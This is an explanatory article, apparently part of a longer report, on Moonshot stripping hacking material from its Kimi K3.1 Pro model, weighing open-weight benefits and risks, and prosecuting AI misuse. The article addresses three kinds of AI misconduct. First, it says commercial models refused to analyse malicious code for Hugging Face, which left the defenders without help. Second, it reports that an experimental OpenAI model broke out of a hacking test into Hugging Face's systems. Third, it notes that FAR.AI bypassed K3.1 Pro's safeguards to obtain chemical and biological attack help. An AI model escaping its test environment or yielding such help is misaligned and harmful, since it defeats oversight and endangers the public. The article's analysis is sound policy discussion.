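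Moonshot tried this with hacking in K3.1 Pro. According to Maier, it found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot tested whether the model could make programs with recently disclosed flaws run any code it chose, with up to three attempts at each task. A version trained with the hacking data solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor solved 33%.

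The removal therefore doubled the failures, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. The rest presumably came from K3.1 Pro's better general coding, since understanding how a program works helps in breaking it. Hacking may be the worst subject for this approach, because removing the underlying skill would make the model less useful to every programmer.

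The test is Moonshot's own, so outsiders can't check how representative its tasks are. Neither Maier nor AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) gives the number of tasks, so readers can't tell how likely it is that the gap between the two scores is due to chance. The scores would fit the two versions solving 19 and 17 tasks out of 21, a gap that could easily be chance, or 181 and 162 out of 200, which chance would be unlikely to explain.

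Even so, the comparison between the two versions is more informative than either score alone, because both scores come from the same test. A score of 81% doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro can break into four programs out of five. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never ran its own code in the 41 tasks that UK AISI and CAISI set it, so Moonshot's test was probably easier. Moonshot also had little reason to invent such a modest result.

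The published accounts of the removal mention only hacking. Moonshot could have removed biology and chemistry material too, but it would have had strong reason to announce that, especially after the BBC's report. FAR.AI also used its bypass to get harmful help from K3.1 Pro on chemical and biological attacks, which suggests that the model still contained some information about them.

Removing dangerous material may work better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data before training models from scratch. The filtering didn't hurt performance on unrelated tasks, and the models strongly resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. Such training usually undoes ordinary refusal training much sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when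 someone put it in the conversation.

This result may not carry over to Kimi. The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, about 400 times fewer than K3, and the researchers filtered the data before training began. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started from a model that had already learned whatever was in K3's data. Restoring knowledge left over from that stage would probably be easier than teaching the model something new. Kimi can also search the web for information it lacks.

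Removing dangerous information from the model would still be worth trying for biology. It would make misuse harder for people who download the model, whom filters and bans can't stop. But it would also make the model less useful to scientists who study dangerous viruses.

### The case for open weights

This summer, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

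Asked about Kimi by the BBC, Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that open models might end up in the wrong hands but said they could also help defend computer networks, according to the report Albanian Daily News reprinted. A victim might need a model to explain the same code that an attacker wants it to improve, so a model that refuses to work with that code can't help the victim either.

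The example shows that strict safeguards can do harm, but it doesn't prove that Hugging Face needed an open-weight model. A closed model with special access for security teams might have worked just as well. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer such access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A company under attack may also not have time to apply for it.

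Moonshot makes the related argument that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. NTIA, an American government agency, noted in a report on open models that they also let people work on confidential data without sending it to anyone else. Open models also make outside testing easier. Agarwal could compare K3 with and without its filter only because Moonshot had published the weights, and nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with its closed models.

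Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models was to prevent power from becoming concentrated. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions would keep capable models from malicious people, who could get them elsewhere. According to a Mozilla report cited by Hall, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

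Stoica's argument is strong against restrictions in one country, but it is a weaker excuse for an individual developer, because each additional capable model still makes misuse a little easier. It fails for a developer whose open model would be the most capable yet.

Moonshot seems to accept that last point. AsiaOne reported that when the company launched K3.1 Pro, it said its open models should not push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is sensible, but it is based only on what the models can do. A downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro may have none of the filters and account checks that closed models have, so it can be easier to misuse than a closed model that is equally good at hacking.

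For most uses, the benefits of open weights are probably worth this risk. The case for open weights is weakest for biological weapons, because one success could kill many people and defenders have less to gain from a model that anyone can alter. A developer could reasonably remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model before publishing it, but keep its ability to find software flaws.

### Should more effort go into prosecuting misuse?

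Woodward and Garraghan both think more focus should go to identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. Woodward doubts that international regulation can keep up with the technology, and told the BBC: "It's taken us decades to agree on the format of telephone numbers."

One clear advantage of prosecution over technical safeguards is that it applies to the person, regardless of whether the model was open or closed or how the person got past its refusals. A fraudster who uses a downloaded copy of Kimi has still committed fraud. The threat of prison may also deter people who would be willing to risk losing an account.

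But the police have to find the person first, which is much easier with a hosted service because it may have payment details and a record of the conversation. Someone also has to alert the police. OpenAI suspended the users in The Wall Street Journal's report without informing the authorities, whereas Anthropic says it shared information about the misuse it found where appropriate. A duty to report the most serious cases would fit well with Woodward and Garraghan's proposal, but it would need a high threshold because most people who ask about poisons don't plan to use them.

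Intent would be hard to prove as well. If Anthropic's investigators couldn't decide whether a scientist was developing a weapon, a prosecutor would struggle to convince a jury from the same conversations. Prosecution also does little to deter people who expect to die in their attack, or who work for a government that won't hand them over.

It will work best against crimes such as fraud and ordinary hacking, where offenders usually want to stay out of prison and the police can investigate after the event. Investigating a biological attack afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have urged the US Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check orders for dangerous sequences. These checks would happen before anyone was hurt, and would work the same way whether the buyer had used Kimi, ChatGPT or a textbook.
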